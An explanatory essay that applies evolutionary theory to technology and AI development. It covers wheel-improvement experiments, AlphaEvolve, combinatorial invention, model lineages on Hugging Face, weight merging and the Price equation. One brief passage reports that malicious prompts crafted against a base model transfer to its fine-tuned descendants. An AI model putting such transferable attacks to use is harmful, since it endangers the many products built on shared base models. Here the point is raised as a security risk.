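Alain's boat builders improved something they did not fully understand. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested in a laboratory whether people can do this. They built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and let it roll down a sloping track one metre long. Its speed depends on the weights' distance from the hub, because closer weights make the wheel easier to spin, and on their balance, because an off-centre arrangement can give it a better start.

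The participants were French university students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reported that the average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. After the attempts, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The average score was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth, so the students' measured understanding did not improve with the wheel.

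In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory for their successors, but the wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories covered only one of the two factors, or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying arrangements that would have taught them about the other. Derex told Scientific American that they "get stuck with a partially correct solution".

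The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. For each pair, the students could choose the left wheel, the right wheel or "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer was correct equally often might have chosen it about a third of the time. The Lyon team built its own wheel, removed the "no difference" option, wrote longer tests and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. They report in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that understanding then rose along with speed.

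A third team, in Gothenburg, ran 18 chains with 90 participants and confirmed that the wheels became faster (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). Scores on the original kind of test rose slightly but had no relation to wheel speed. The written theories, which the team marked from 0 to 4, improved over the first four generations, and people who wrote better theories also tended to build faster wheels. The team concluded that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. They also doubted that moving sliders on a screen could reveal much about prehistoric toolmaking.

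So the improvement in speed is well established, but the claim that understanding stood still is not. Even the first version gives little support for blind tinkering. The anthropologist Olivier Morin pointed out in Scientific American that the students avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements, and a chain had only 25 attempts. Unless fast arrangements are very common, the students must have had useful hunches. Boyd still thought the evidence favoured culture over individual cleverness. He cited an earlier computer experiment he had run with Derex, in which learning from others gave a greater advantage on harder tasks. But his argument is about where people get their designs, and they could still be guided by intuition and partial understanding when they change them.

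### Trial and error in machine-learning research

AI development mixes the two kinds of variation in an unusual way. Training is about as guided as any process can be, because the program calculates which way to move every weight. Researchers have no such calculation to follow when they choose the architecture and the training method.

In 2020 Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer architecture behind most language models, published *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. He changed a step in every layer of the network so that it multiplied two results together, with one acting as a gate on the other. All five gated versions predicted text better than the three ungated ones he compared them with. Shazeer offered no explanation and jokingly attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Many later models, including Meta's Llama series, adopted one of these versions. Other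 researchers had already found gates useful in a different kind of network, so his search wasn't blind. Much like the students with the wheel, he had a good hunch about where to look but no theory of why it worked.

Most such hunches do worse. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase and compared them under the same conditions. Most produced no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes or ones developed in that same codebase. Shazeer's gates helped, although he was a co-author of the paper and had used closely related code. All these changes had looked good enough to publish, so the ideas that researchers try in private presumably succeed even less often.

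Experts are also poor at predicting which ideas will succeed. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned projects, and each researcher spent over 100 hours on the work. Experts had proposed some of the projects, and a language model had proposed the rest. Reviewers rated the model's ideas higher when they had only the written proposals. After they saw the results, scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the experts' ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

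In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an AI agent for about two days to improve the program that trains a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. About 97% of the attempts failed, but the agent still succeeded far more often than a blind search would have, because random changes to a program usually stop it from running and very rarely make it faster. The agent still needed experiments to find out which of its proposals worked.

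The evidence from research therefore fits something between blind trial and deliberate design. AI researchers, human or machine, know enough to limit their search to a small, promising part of the space of designs, but they can only weakly predict which of those designs will work and have to run experiments to find out.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built this division of labour into AlphaEvolve, a system it announced in May 2025. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, and an automatic test selects among the results. Earlier evolutionary algorithms mostly changed programs at random or swapped pieces between them, whereas AlphaEvolve's model was trained on a great deal of code and can use that training to propose changes that might help.

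The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve stores the starting program and its score in a database. In each round, it picks a parent from the database, along with a few other programs that scored well or took a different approach, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model then writes a set of edits to the parent. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that it spends little computation on bad candidates. If the program passes, AlphaEvolve adds it to the database with its score. The database keeps several partly separate populations and reserves places for different kinds of programs, so that one successful family doesn't crowd out the rest.

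AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, with four rows and four columns. It uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The method taught in schools needs 64, and one that Volker Strassen discovered in 1969 needs 49 when applied twice over. AlphaEvolve found its method indirectly. It kept a database of programs that search for such methods and produced better ones over many rounds. DeepMind reported that, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses.

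By Lewontin's conditions this is a Darwinian process. The programs differ, offspring resemble their parents, and high scorers have more offspring. But the variation is heavily guided, because the model is given what has worked before and can generate reasons for an edit. DeepMind removed parts of the system in turn and found that both the selection and the guidance improved results. Results were worse when every attempt started from the original program, so that improvements could not accumulate, when the system used only a small language model, and when the prompt lacked background information about the problem.

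Comparing AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, an older DeepMind system, gives a rough idea of how many trials better guidance can save. FunSearch also combined a language model with an evolutionary database, but its model was weaker and received less information. DeepMind says FunSearch needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. Foresight can't account for all of this thousandfold difference, since DeepMind changed other parts of the system too.

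AlphaEvolve needs a test that a computer can run quickly and that is hard to game. The multiplications in an algorithm are easy to count, but there is no comparable test of whether a chatbot gives good advice. In every case, a person had to choose the problem and decide what to reward.

### How much foresight shortens the search

The value of foresight depends on whether a half-right design works better than a wrong one. Suppose a new kind of knife has ten features with four options each, which makes 1,048,576 possible knives, and that only one works and the rest are equally useless. A cutler who tries them blindly will need about 524,000 attempts on average. If he knows just enough about each feature to rule out two of its four options, only 1,024 knives remain, and he will need about 512 attempts on average, roughly a thousandth as many.

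If each correct feature makes the knife slightly better, the blind cutler can vary one feature at a time, keep whatever helps, and reach the best knife after at most 30 changes. The same knowledge cuts this to ten. Foresight then speeds up the search by a factor of three instead of a thousand, because selection can guide most of the search. On a fitness landscape, the earlier case is a single spike on a plain, and this one is a steady slope. The uranium bomb was close to a spike, since its makers would have learned little about the missing half from a half-right bomb. AlphaEvolve does best on a slope, where its test gives partial credit.

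An agent can try 700 changes to a small model in two days, but a flagship model costs too much for any company to train 700 versions and pick the best. Developers therefore experiment on small models and apply the changes that help to large ones. Karpathy's 20 changes came from a smaller model and still helped on one twice as deep. Trial and error can substitute for theory in this way, provided that changes that help small models also help large ones.

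Foresight can also rule out the right answer. If the cutler has a 5% chance of wrongly discarding the best option for each feature, there is a 40% chance that he will never try the best knife. The students with half a theory of the wheel made this kind of mistake, and language models can too. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si and colleagues had models propose changes to AI training methods and ran the experiments automatically. An evolutionary search that fed the results back into later proposals cut the time for one training task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. When the researchers instead trained the model to propose ideas that scored well, its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because the model had settled on a few simple changes that usually worked.

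## Recombination: building new technologies from old ones

The gates that Noam Shazeer added to the transformer came from another kind of neural network, where other researchers had already found them useful. His contribution was to join two existing designs. Biologists call it recombination when parts of two or more existing variants form a new one, as happens in animals whenever a mother's and a father's genes combine in a child. The economist W. Brian Arthur thinks most new technology comes about in a similar way.

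### Arthur's theory

In the history of radio, one of Arthur's examples, each invention became a part for later ones. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, a kind of vacuum tube, with other circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier let them build an oscillator, which produces a pure wave, and they could use both to build a mixer, which shifts signals from one frequency to another. They then combined these devices with some standard parts to make continuous-wave transmitters and receivers, which eventually led to broadcasting.

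Arthur calls the building of new technologies from old ones combinatorial evolution. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) adds a second source of novelty. People occasionally use existing technology to capture a newly discovered natural phenomenon, which gives them a building block that no combination of the old ones contained. For example, physicists found X-rays with vacuum tubes, and doctors soon used them to look at bones.

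He considers both mechanisms "not at all Darwinian". In a 2019 talk, *Combinatorial evolution*, he granted that every technology descends from earlier ones but denied that radically new ones arise by accumulating small changes. That counts against gradual change but leaves open whether the process is Darwinian. If engineers reuse successful combinations more often than failed ones, selection is occurring, even if each step is large.

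Inheritance is a harder problem for a Darwinian account. Lewontin's conditions require offspring to resemble their parents, and a radio transmitter looks nothing like a triode. But the triode passes almost unchanged into transmitters, receivers and amplifiers, much as a gene passes through many bodies. The conditions therefore fit components better than whole devices, and a component's fitness is the number of later designs that include it.

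### Circuits that build on circuits

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), Arthur and Wolfgang Polak used a computer program to test whether combination can produce complicated things from very simple ones. The program starts with a single part, a NAND gate, which is a switch with two inputs that outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. At each step the program picks up to 12 existing parts, wires them together at random and compares the results with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers or checking whether they are equal. A truth table defines each need by giving the correct output for every possible input.

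The program keeps a circuit that meets a need better than all existing circuits, or that does the same job more efficiently. It replaces the old circuit with the new one wherever the old one was used, and later circuits can include the new one as a single part. The program also keeps partly correct circuits. One of these, Tech-712, added two 2-bit numbers but got the lowest digit of the sum wrong. The program later completed the adder by attaching circuitry that corrected this digit.

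An eight-bit adder, which adds two numbers of up to 255, shows how much the earlier parts matter. It has 16 inputs and therefore 65,536 possible input patterns. For each pattern its nine outputs could show any of 512 answers, so the number of possible functions is

512^65,536 ≈ 10^177,554.

A random search has practically no chance of finding the right circuit. But when Arthur and Polak gave the program a short list of needs leading up to the adder, it built one within 64,000 steps. With the full list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a four-bit adder, because the program also built many circuits that had nothing to do with addition.

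They then removed one item from the short list, the full adder, which adds two digits and a carry from the previous column. In a million steps, the program did not find even a two-bit adder. Without a reward for the intermediate circuit, the two-bit adder was like the ten-feature knife, in that every part had to be right before it worked.

The program also made old technologies obsolete. When a better circuit replaced an old one, parts that only the old one had used fell out of use too, and sometimes so did the parts they were built from. Arthur and Polak compare these cascades to the decline of carriage making and blacksmithing after cars replaced horses. Most cascades were small, but a few were large.

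Arthur and Polak wrote the program's list of needs themselves, and its harder items mostly repeat the patterns of its easier ones, which helped the program. When they used random truth tables as goals instead, the program often failed to reach them. The simulation therefore shows that combination can produce complexity if simple, useful things are steps toward complicated ones. Historians have to establish how often that has been true. Radar is a good example, since its inventors needed amplifiers and wave generators that engineers had already built for radio.

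Arthur and Polak note that the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues found the same dependence on stepping stones in a simulation of biological evolution. This fits badly with Arthur's claim that the mechanism is not Darwinian. His program varies designs at random, keeps the more useful ones and builds on them. It differs from a textbook account of natural selection mainly in how it makes variants.

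### Two centuries of patents

Real inventors don't wire parts together at random, but patent records give some idea of how often they combine existing ones. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make the invention new. It has about 161,000 codes, and when it adds one, it relabels older patents that used the same technology. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analysed the codes of patents granted from 1790 to 2010.

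They found that 77% of the patents had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. Until around 1870 the number of codes grew as fast as the number of patents. After that, new codes became much rarer, while new combinations kept pace with patents. Throughout the period, about 60% of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used. Inventors are unlikely to run out of combinations soon, since 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs, and many patents have more than two codes.

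These figures support Arthur's view that inventors mostly work with existing parts, but they don't show that most inventions are radical. A patent with 20 codes counts as a new combination even if it differs from an earlier one by a single code. Youn and colleagues also found that about half of patents with several codes now draw them all from one broad class of technology, compared with about 30% in the decades after the Second World War. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, a major invention, took 20 of its 24 codes from one class. The 40% of patents that reuse a combination are probably the kind of refinements gradualists have in mind. Because examiners choose the codes, a slowdown in new codes may partly reflect how the patent office classifies inventions.

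### Branches that rejoin

Darwin pictured the history of life as a tree. A species splits in two, and the two eventually become too different to interbreed, so a useful mutation in cats never reaches dogs. In technology, separate branches often join again. A clock radio descends from both clocks and radios. Designers can also take features from a competitor's current product. This is horizontal transmission, which means inheritance from contemporaries or other lineages instead of from a parent.

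Horizontal transmission can cause errors when biologists reconstruct family trees. Biologists often list the features of each species and choose the tree that requires the fewest changes. Suppose that knife workshops B and C split off from the same older workshop and inherited two of its innovations, a curved blade and a bone handle. Workshop A belongs to a separate line, which invented a hinge, a lock and a thumb notch. C then copies all three from A. On the true tree, where B and C are closest relatives, the hinge, lock and notch must each arise twice and the blade and handle once each, for a total of eight changes. If A and C were closest relatives, the total would be seven, so a biologist who had only the knives as evidence would choose the wrong tree.

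The biologists Ilya Tëmkin and Niles Eldredge made this argument in *Phylogenetics and Material Cultural Evolution* (2007), using musical instruments, including the cornet, a brass instrument resembling a short trumpet. Eldredge, a palaeontologist, collects cornets, and their history is known well enough to check a reconstructed family tree against it. Makers adopted one another's valves and layouts, so two cornets may share a feature because one maker copied a rival. A maker can also revive a feature from an old catalogue, whereas an extinct animal can't have more offspring. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, an article mainly about growth formulas derived from combination, cites the cornet research as evidence of both similarities to biology and deep differences from it. It also notes that artefacts have nothing like a genome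 for researchers to compare.

Biological lineages sometimes exchange genes or merge, however, instead of only branching as in Darwin's tree. Bacteria of different species exchange genes, often on small rings of DNA called plasmids, and resistance to antibiotics spreads this way. Bread wheat descends from crosses between different grasses. The origin of the complex cells of animals and plants, which Dawkins compares with AI, was also a merger. One microbe took in another, whose descendants still supply our cells with energy.

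Bacteria also transmit genes horizontally, and their evolution is still Darwinian, so horizontal transmission doesn't make technology un-Darwinian. But it does make cats and dogs poor models for technology. Biologists who study bacteria often trace the history of a single gene, which may differ from the history of the cells that carry it. A historian of the cornet can likewise trace the valve from one instrument to another.

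### Family trees on Hugging Face

The parentage of AI models is unusually well documented. Developers share models on the website Hugging Face, and anyone who uploads a fine-tuned model can list the model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) assembles family trees from data on 1.86 million models on the site. In these trees, a model's parent is the model it was fine-tuned from, and models with the same parent are siblings.

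One family tree begins with a Granite language model from IBM. Eighteen models were derived directly from it, five by fine-tuning and 13 by compression. Only two of the 18 led to further models, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations. Elsewhere on the site, some lines of descent reach nearly 40 generations.

To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, the labels that record a model's licence, languages, task and so on. They turned each set of labels into a list of numbers, one per term, giving more weight to terms that few models use. If *v* and *w* are the lists for two models, their similarity is

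(*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|),

the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the models use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common.

Relatives were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each child changed 15% of its parent's labels at random, it would share 85% of them with the parent, but two siblings would share only about 72% with each other, because each would have its own errors. Siblings on Hugging Face must therefore tend to change in the same direction.

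Laufer and colleagues call these directional changes drifts, although geneticists use "drift" for changes due to chance. Among 320,065 recorded pairs of parent and child, 15% had different licences. When the researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, 84% of the changes went in the same direction. Most were from licences that restrict use, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to more permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Parents often listed many languages, while their children listed only English or a few others. A parent's documentation was also about twice as long as its child's on average.

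The researchers attribute these drifts to pressures from markets and developers' habits. In Price's equation, though, a difference between parents and their children belongs to the copying term, not the selection term. To find selection, one would have to check whether permissively licensed models have more children than restricted ones. Some of the similarity between siblings may also come from developers' fine-tuning software, since about 30% of the descendants' descriptions include a phrase such as "automatically generated". A licence is also not part of a model's weights, and metadata can show how developers label their models but shows much less about the behaviour the models inherit.

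The records also have large gaps. They cover only openly shared models, so the flagship models that companies keep on their own computers are missing. Models of different sizes from one company count as unrelated, even if the same team trained them by the same method. Parentage is also self-reported, and Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that the site has no way to verify it. They propose a test that doesn't require access to the weights. Fine-tuning a model raises the probability it gives to the training examples, and the model's descendants keep part of this increase. In 25 small experimental trees, the test picked the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the original training examples. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models.

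Both teams excluded models with more than one parent because these don't fit on a tree. Such models are still relatively rare on Hugging Face, but they are the closest thing in AI to sexual reproduction.

### How developers merge models

A developer can make a model with two parents by averaging their weights. This usually requires parents that come from the same base model, so that each weight has a similar role in both. If *θ*₀ is the base model's set of weights, and Δ_A and Δ_B are the changes that fine-tuning made in each parent, the merged model is

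*θ* = *θ*₀ + ½(Δ_A + Δ_B).

Averaging the weights of two models takes far less computing than training a model. If parent A has learned arithmetic and parent B word puzzles, the merged model may be able to do both. But averaging halves the changes that training made to each parent's weights, and with ten parents each change would be a tenth as large. More elaborate methods first look for weights that the parents have moved in opposite directions and resolve the conflict. Instead of averaging, a developer can also keep both specialists and send each question to the right one, which is called routing.

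In animals, a child inherits its parents' genes intact rather than averaged, and can pass them on at full strength. In 1867, before biologists knew this, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that if children were blends of their parents, a rare advantage would be halved in every generation until it disappeared. His objection does apply to AI models that are merged by averaging.

### A population genetics of AI models

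In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), Giorgio Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, works out this comparison in detail. He treats training a model on an earlier model's output as asexual reproduction and merging models as sexual reproduction. He discloses that two Claude models wrote the code and the first draft under his direction. The paper is a preprint, and most of its tests on language models use only three to five repetitions, so the smaller differences it reports are uncertain.

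He began with a simulation in which a model's knowledge is a list of 1,000 items, a few common and most rare. The "child" model is trained on 200 random samples of its parent's output and learns their frequencies exactly. This is the same process as genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. An item that makes up one in 200 of the parent's output has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample. If it is absent, it disappears from the line permanently, even though nothing selected against it.

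New data from the real world can prevent this, much as immigrants bring lost genes back to an island. Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two random samples differ. If each generation gets *m* real samples along with a much larger number from its parent, diversity settles at a fraction of about

2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however much model output the child also sees. But common items dominate this measure. For an item that occurs once in 10,000 real samples, a developer would have to add about 10,000 samples per generation to have even a 63% chance of including it.

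Real networks differed from the simulation but deteriorated in a similar way. Gilestro trained an image generator on 30 kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each new generator only on the previous one's drawings. After 15 generations, the generator drew only one kind. When real digits made up about 10% of the training data, all 30 kinds survived.

Merging could restore abilities that separate lineages had lost. In one test, two small image classifiers had each lost the ability to recognise the classes that the other still recognised, and each scored about 50%. A model made by averaging their weights scored 95.5%. Gilestro also trained small language models to specialise in list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. On easy versions of the tasks, with a base model of half a billion weights, a merged model scored 65% and the best specialist 59%. On hard versions, with a base model of 7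 billion weights, averaging did no better than the best specialist, at 41%, while routing reached 50%. Averaging had diluted the specialists' abilities, as Jenkin's argument predicts.

The longest experiment followed three lineages of a language model with 1.5 billion weights for six generations. In each generation, a lineage learned one new skill, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to, and practised some examples of its old skills. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders.

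| Rule for merging | Average accuracy on all six skills at the end |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 79% |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 27% |

Optional merging gave the lineages an early lead, 68% against 60%, because they picked up skills from one another sooner. It didn't raise the final level, since every lineage eventually learned all six skills. Forced merging with another lineage was disastrous because it destroyed skills that the lineages had already learned. Gilestro expected that lineages with a choice would refuse a merge when the partner had nothing new to offer. Instead, they refused more often in later generations whether or not the partner had something new, and he could not fully explain why.

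Much of the performance lost in merging came from parents answering the same question differently. In one test, Gilestro trained two specialists to sort in opposite directions when given the same instruction, "sort this list". Their merged model scored between 2% and 16% on these questions, below either parent. Training the parents longer on unrelated tasks moved their weights further apart but did not cause this harm. Across 39 pairs of specialists, how often the parents disagreed predicted the loss moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.45), while the distance between their weights did not.

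Like many biological models of sex, this experiment mostly leaves out selection, because every lineage survived. In another run, Gilestro replaced the worst lineage in each generation with a copy of the best. Average scores rose sooner but ended at about the same level. The analogy therefore leads to useful predictions about inheritance, including some that failed, but it is little help in predicting which models developers will want to reproduce.

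### Advances that spread between lineages

In a population that reproduces asexually, useful mutations that arise in two different individuals can't be combined in one descendant, so a single lineage has to produce both. Sexual reproduction can combine mutations from different lineages, and borrowing does the same for technology. Suppose ten AI companies each find one improvement a year that cuts the cost of training by 10%. Without borrowing, each company's cost falls by 10% a year. If all ten improvements are different, work together and spread to every company, it falls by 65% a year. That is an upper limit, because companies often find the same improvement, and most of the published changes that Narang and colleagues tested did not help in a common codebase.

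Methods can spread quickly even when weights don't. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the weights and most of the method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a comparable model, and described how it had trained the model. A company cannot merge a rival's closed model into its own, but it can rebuild the method or use distillation. Once somebody publishes a method that works, developers can use it in dozens of lineages.

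A forecast of AI based on one company's record will miss advances that the company is about to borrow from others. A forecast should instead start from the best methods found anywhere and allow for the time others need to rebuild them. Because methods spread between companies, a method can outlast the company that invented it, and a forecast of what the best models will be able to do is likely to be more reliable than a forecast of which company will own them.

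A technology can also inherit faults from the ones it is built from. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that malicious prompts developed on a base model work better against its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models do. If thousands of products descend from a few base models, a weakness found in one of those models may also exist in many of the products.

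## Selection: what decides which designs spread

The more developers select a base model over its rivals, the more products inherit its faults. AI models clearly improve from year to year, but it is much less clear how much of the improvement comes from selection and what the people selecting reward.

### Dividing the credit between selection and design

Price's equation can separate the effect of selection from that of engineers' improvements. Suppose that three equally common AI models score 40, 50 and 60 on a test. Developers prefer to build on the better models, so the three leave an average of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 descendants, respectively. Engineers also make every descendant score 5 points higher than its parent.

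The average score starts at 50. If the descendants only matched their parents, the next average would be

(0.5 × 40 + 1 × 50 + 1.5 × 60) / 3 = 53.3,

because the best model has the most descendants. Selection therefore contributes 3.3 points. The engineers contribute the other 5, and the new average is 58.3.

The same steps work for any population. Let *qᵢ* be the share of type *i*, *zᵢ* its trait, and *fᵢ* the number of descendants it leaves relative to the average. Its descendants make up a share *qᵢfᵢ* of the next generation, and their trait is *zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

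Δ*z̄* = Σ *qᵢfᵢ*(*zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*) − Σ *qᵢzᵢ* = Σ *qᵢ*(*fᵢ* − 1)*zᵢ* + Σ *qᵢfᵢ*Δ*zᵢ*.

Since the average of *f* is 1, the first sum on the right is the covariance of *f* and *z*. The second is the average change from parent to descendant, weighted by each parent's number of descendants. The change in a trait's average therefore equals a selection term plus a transmission term.

The weighting in the transmission term can change the result. If the engineers added nothing to the worst model's descendants, 5 points to the middle one's and 10 to the best one's, their contribution would be 6.7 points instead of 5, because the larger improvements would go to the models that were copied more.

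In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), the biologist Steven Frank stresses that the transmission term covers everything except selection, and he mentions lightning and new sources of food. In AI it would include a leak of the test questions, which raises scores without improving the design. Critics call the Price equation a tautology, as empty as the advice to score one goal more than the other team. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, and says he was the first to call it one. The equation rewrites a change that has already happened and can't predict the next one, but it shows where the change came from.

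What counts as selection also depends on the level one looks at. Suppose the engineers made two versions of each descendant, one no better than its parent and one 5 points better, and discarded the worse one. An outsider who saw only the versions they kept would credit all 5 points to design. Inside the company, the average version was only 2.5 points better than its parent, and selection between versions added the other 2.5. Frank notes that the equation allows for this, because one can apply it again within each group. In a real case, Karpathy's agent discarded nearly all of its changes, but anyone who saw only the finished program would credit the whole improvement to design.

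### Change in the direction of good design

The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle thinks people are often wrong to credit selection when a tradition gets steadily better suited to its users. His paper *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five old ones. In the first version, singers with simple, predictable songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers with complicated songs had more prestige and attracted more learners, who still simplified what they heard. Songs became simpler at much the same rate in all three, even though selection in the third favoured complexity.

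The same can happen in the AI example. Suppose that the model scoring 40 is so cheap that it leaves 1.5 descendants, while the one scoring 60 leaves 0.5. Selection then lowers the average by 3.3 points, but the engineers add 5, so the average still rises by 1.7. A chart of average scores would show progress but not that developers were choosing the weaker models.

Nettle points out that biologists can usually ignore the transmission term, because cells copy DNA regardless of what it encodes. He would therefore reserve the word "Darwinian" for cases where selection is mainly responsible for good design. By that standard, a company that trains one flagship model a year and retires the old one is hardly Darwinian. Each model has exactly one successor, so the selection term is zero and all the improvement falls under the transmission term, including any that came from selection among the company's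 own experiments.

### Fisher's theorem

Fitness is itself a trait, so Price's equation applies to it too. Let *w* be the number of descendants a type leaves, and suppose that descendants inherit their parent's fitness exactly. The transmission term disappears, leaving

Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*) / *w̄*.

This is a version of the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection". In the original example, the variance is one sixth, so average fitness rises from 1 to 1.17. A variance is never negative, so selection alone can't lower average fitness. The more the types differ in fitness, the faster the average rises. If the three models left 0, 1 and 2 descendants, the rise would be four times as large. But selection uses up the variation it depends on. Without the engineers, the average test score would approach 60 but never exceed it, because no model in the population scores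 higher.

Harris (2026) explains in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that the theorem holds only without mutation. It therefore does not guarantee progress. Most mutations in living things reduce fitness, so the transmission term lowers average fitness while selection raises it. Engineers usually improve the models they work on, so in AI the transmission term is more likely to raise average fitness too.

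The guarantee also fails when the market changes, because a model's fitness depends on its rivals. Developers may build thousands of products on a model this year and none next year, even if its weights stay the same. A rise in average fitness also doesn't necessarily make models more useful.

### More and less Darwinian

Selection can account for anything from none of a change to all of it, so the question of whether a process is Darwinian may not have a yes-or-no answer. Godfrey-Smith developed this idea in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He placed every population in a space with several dimensions, each measuring a property that affects how well natural selection works. Paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures, occupy one region. Other populations are minimal or marginal cases.

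O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five of the properties and explains how he used them. Godfrey-Smith was content to score them as high, intermediate or low. A rough placement of species, products and AI models on that scale might look like this:

| Property | Animal species | Consumer products | Fine-tuned AI models | Flagship AI designs |
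|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance | High | Intermediate | High | Intermediate |
| Amount of variation | High | High | High | Low |
| Competition between individuals | Intermediate to high | High | Low | High |
| Continuity (small changes in design have small effects on fitness) | Mostly high | Mixed | Mostly high | Mixed |
| Dependence of fitness on an individual's own features | Mostly high | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate |

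Animals come closest to the paradigm, although a lightning strike can kill even the fittest. Products inherit less faithfully because a rival has to rebuild what it copies, and their success depends less on their own features because advertising and shelf space also drive sales. Fine-tuned models inherit more faithfully than products do, but they barely compete for space, since downloading one model does not remove another. Flagship designs compete strongly for customers, but only a handful of companies make them, so there are few variants to choose from.

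A running copy of a model would score close to zero on the last property, because the company starts or stops identical copies according to demand. Godfrey-Smith described something similar in animals, whose cells descend from cells that once lived and competed on their own. A body cell's chances now depend mostly on where it is and very little on its own character, a loss he called "de-Darwinization". Keeping one master file of weights has a comparable effect on the copies.

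O'Connor doubts that one score per property always captures what matters. One fitness landscape might be half flat and half cliffs, while another is moderately bumpy everywhere. Both might have the same average continuity, but populations would evolve very differently on them. The "Mixed" entry in the table doesn't show this kind of difference. Doubling a model's size may have a predictable effect, while a small bug in the training program can ruin the run. She still finds the space useful for thinking about unusual cases, which is all that Godfrey-Smith claimed for it.

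Godfrey-Smith also argued that the more a tradition relies on the intelligence of the people passing it on, the less Darwinian it is. On that view, AI research should become less Darwinian as researchers understand their models better. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* adds that selection could still help explain complex designs, because once a useful design is common, more people can find the next improvement. The transformer is probably an example, since so many researchers use it that they often find improvements that any one of them would be unlikely to find.

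Flagships also fit the scheme badly because a model trained from fresh random values has no parent in the sense that a fine-tuned model does. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, argue that selection can operate anyway. They simulated two types of unit that never reproduce. Instead, the surroundings produce the units, and each unit leaves a lasting change that makes the surroundings produce more of its type. The program regularly wiped out every unit, but the type that changed its surroundings more could still take over. A successful flagship may similarly leave its company with money, data and experienced staff for making another like it. However, the simulation contained no new variants, so it shows how an existing type can spread but not how improvements accumulate.

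### Who selects AI models

Harris assumes that humans set the fitness of an AI system by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive. Companies already work roughly like this. Their managers choose which designs get a full-scale training run, and a design that never gets one is unlikely to have descendants. They have to choose before the model exists, so they rely on small experiments and their own expectations.

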